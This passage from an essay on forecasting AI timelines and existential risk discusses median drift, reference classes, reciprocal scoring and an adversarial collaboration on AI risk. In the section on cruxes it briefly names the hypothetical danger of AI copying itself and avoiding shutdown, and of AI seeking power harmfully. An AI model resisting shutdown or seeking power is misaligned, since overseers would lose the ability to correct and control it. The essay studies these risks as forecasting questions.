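The site reports medians, but the rule about average revisions applies to probabilities and means, so even a perfectly rational forecaster's median can move predictably. Ord divides one of Kokotajlo's recent forecasts into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance that AI matches top human experts during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The median is 2030. If the current term ends in January 2029 without such an AI, and Kokotajlo learns nothing else, 72% of the probability remains. Half of that is 36%, just over the 35% he gives the next term,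 so his median moves nearly three years later, to early 2033, just because time has passed.

Part of any recent shift towards later dates may therefore reflect the passage of time rather than a change of mind. By the same reasoning, the earlier 40-year shift in the other direction reflects a larger change of mind than it appears to, because the news had to outweigh this drift towards later dates.

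A second problem is that dates have no fixed scale. A large total movement in probabilities is suspicious because they must stay between 0 and 1, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however wild, could be likely for a rational person in some possible world. To test a series of dates, we'd also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. If the crowd began with a standard deviation of 40 years, it should have expected squared revisions totalling 40² = 1,600 by the time AGI arrives. A single jump of 40 years would account for all of that. Five steps of 8 years would add up to only 320, which is surprisingly little movement for such a big change, but Augenblick and Rabin also show that too little movement in one series can't establish irrationality. Good news arriving in small, steady amounts would produce the same pattern.

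The crowd also changes as new users arrive and others stop updating their forecasts. Those who joined after ChatGPT may have had different views from the people forecasting in 2020. Metaculus could make its record easier to test by publishing how the probability of AGI before fixed dates, such as 2035 and 2050, has changed among people who forecast throughout, although that record would still cover only one technology's history.

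### Looking up how long other projects took

*Reference-class forecasting* is the best-known remedy for the planning fallacy. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work. The forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, looks up how far each overran its plan, and places the new project within that distribution, largely ignoring the details of the new plan.

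Suppose a laboratory plans to finish a research programme in four years, and someone finds ten comparable programmes. Eight finished, taking 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6 times as long as planned. The backers of the other two abandoned them.

- Half had finished by 1.5 times the planned length, so the new programme has an even chance of finishing within 6 years.
- Eight out of ten had finished by 2.6 times the planned length, which gives an 80% chance within about 10 years.
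- No date gives a 90% chance, because two of the ten never finished.

Including the failures matters, and OpenAI's four-year Superalignment project would be one of them.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the British government recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. An early trial of the method raised the estimate for a proposed Edinburgh tram line from £320 million to £400 million. The line opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, and cost about £776 million. The correction was in the right direction but much too small, though one project can't show whether the method works in general. In Buehler's experiments, students lost their bias when they related past experience to their predictions, which is some evidence that the method helps with dates too.

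Railway planners can compare a new project with many finished railways, but alignment has no finished cases. Forecasters could compare it with a thesis, a drug, the Apollo programme or a famous open problem in mathematics. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can probably find a respectable reference class that gives it. Choosing several classes before looking up any overruns would make this harder. If the classes give very different dates, the forecast should be at least that uncertain.

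### Two numbers and a wide range

Deference is easier to correct for when people report their *own view* and their *all-things-considered view* separately. In the earlier example, a reader counted forecaster A's evidence three times. If A's two followers had said "50% on my own evidence, 75% because I trust A", the reader could have multiplied the odds from the three own views (3 × 1 × 1) and stayed at 75% instead of reaching 96%. Own views are therefore the better starting point for pooling forecasts, although the all-things-considered view is normally the better one to use when making a decision.

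Stating one's own view separately from other people's takes almost no time, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it makes group forecasts more accurate. It's also hard to do honestly. One commenter on Ord's essay usually states a number close to his own view to avoid starting a cascade, but says he can't fully separate that view from other people's because he formed it by talking to many of them.

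To avoid false precision, Ord recommends giving a broad distribution instead of a date. He thinks a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that powerful AI might come next year or six presidential terms from now. A single year hides this range, and people who see only that year may plan as if powerful AI were certain to arrive in the most likely term.

A range can also change practical decisions. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he thinks there is only about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

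Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to prepare for a set of scenarios and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. Their examples are AI that can finish multiweek software projects alone, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Naming these events early also makes it harder to explain away the evidence when it arrives.

One of Ord's readers complained that wide ranges are hard to explain at a dinner party. Another suggested giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, much as American universities do with applicants' test scores. A minister who hears a wide range may also pick only the part they like, which Ord compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt.

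Widening a forecast's distribution corrects overconfidence but not a bias toward early or late dates. If forecasters put AGI ten years too late, doubling their standard deviation leaves their central estimate ten years too late, though it makes the true date less surprising. The range can also be too wide. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over two centuries will never be badly wrong, but it is too vague to be much use.

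### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The 2022 tournament used *reciprocal scoring* for its long-range questions. This method pays forecasters for how closely they predict the median answer of another skilled group, while that group tries to predict theirs. If you expect the other group to reason well, your best guess at its answer is your own best estimate of the truth.

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed paying forecasters for predicting another group's forecast. On questions that did resolve, people paid this way were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. This is encouraging, but those questions had evidence that both groups could find. On p(doom), a forecaster who privately believes 20% but expects the other group to say 3% earns more by writing 3%.

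People also misjudge what others think. Reciprocal scoring would have paid the AI experts in the digital minds survey to give an answer 18 points below what their group believed. The method can discourage careless or eccentric answers, but it can't remove a bias that both groups share, and it might strengthen such a bias by rewarding conformity. Asking people for their own views as well would at least show how much the payment changed their answers.

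### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on evidence that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on relevant subjects. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

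Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
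| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. Many participants said their small changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

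The organisers also asked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should reduce the median pair of participants' 22.7-point disagreement by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. Each side can expect the other's estimate to change while expecting its own to stay the same on average, so this is consistent with the rule that a rational person's average revision is zero.

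Economic effects and many common measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. The two groups also tended to care about different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Good news on one group's questions could therefore leave the other group's views unchanged.

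Much of the disagreement resembles a dispute over reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both patterns are real, and 80 hours of discussion won't show which one AI will follow.

One reader of the results thought the concerned side had lost. He wrote that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't move people with a good forecasting record anywhere near its conclusion. That is a fair challenge, but superforecasters earned their records on questions with much shorter time horizons, and they failed to persuade the experts too. The organisers also chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly. Their views were unusually firm, so their responses may be a poor guide to how a typical researcher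 would respond.

AI is not unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many thought they understood the problem better afterward. Better understanding may be the most realistic result to expect from a debate about p(doom), and it helps in choosing what to measure next even if nobody changes their estimate.

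### Correcting an error that may not be there

A reader who knows about the planning fallacy and wishful thinking may shift every expert's forecast for solving alignment to a later date. Whether this helps depends on how sure the reader is of the direction of the error.

If there is a 60% chance that the experts' dates are 5 years too early and a 40% chance that they are 5 years too late, moving the dates 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 year later gives the smallest average squared error.

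| Correction | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 25 | 5.0 years |
| 1 year later | 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24 | 4.9 years |
| 5 years later | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 6.3 years |

The best possible correction hardly improves on leaving the dates alone, and correcting for the full suspected bias makes them clearly less accurate. But if we were 90% confident that the dates were too early, the best correction would be 4 years and would cut the typical error from 5 years to 3. Correction is worthwhile when there is good evidence, rather than just a strong hunch, about the direction of the bias.

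The experts may also have made the correction already. A researcher who privately expects to need 9 years, but knows about the students' theses, might multiply by 1.64 and say 15. A reader who unknowingly multiplies by 1.64 again gets 24 years, which moves the researcher's original date from 2035 to 2050. Forecasters could prevent this by saying which adjustments they have made, just as they can say whom they have deferred to.

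Steinhardt knew which way to adjust his forecasts for 2023 because the previous year's had just publicly proved wrong. Cotra had no such record to guide her adjustment for algorithmic progress, and none exists for forecasts about aligning superintelligence. A reader who automatically raises every p(doom) to correct for experts' optimism could therefore bias estimates that were unbiased.
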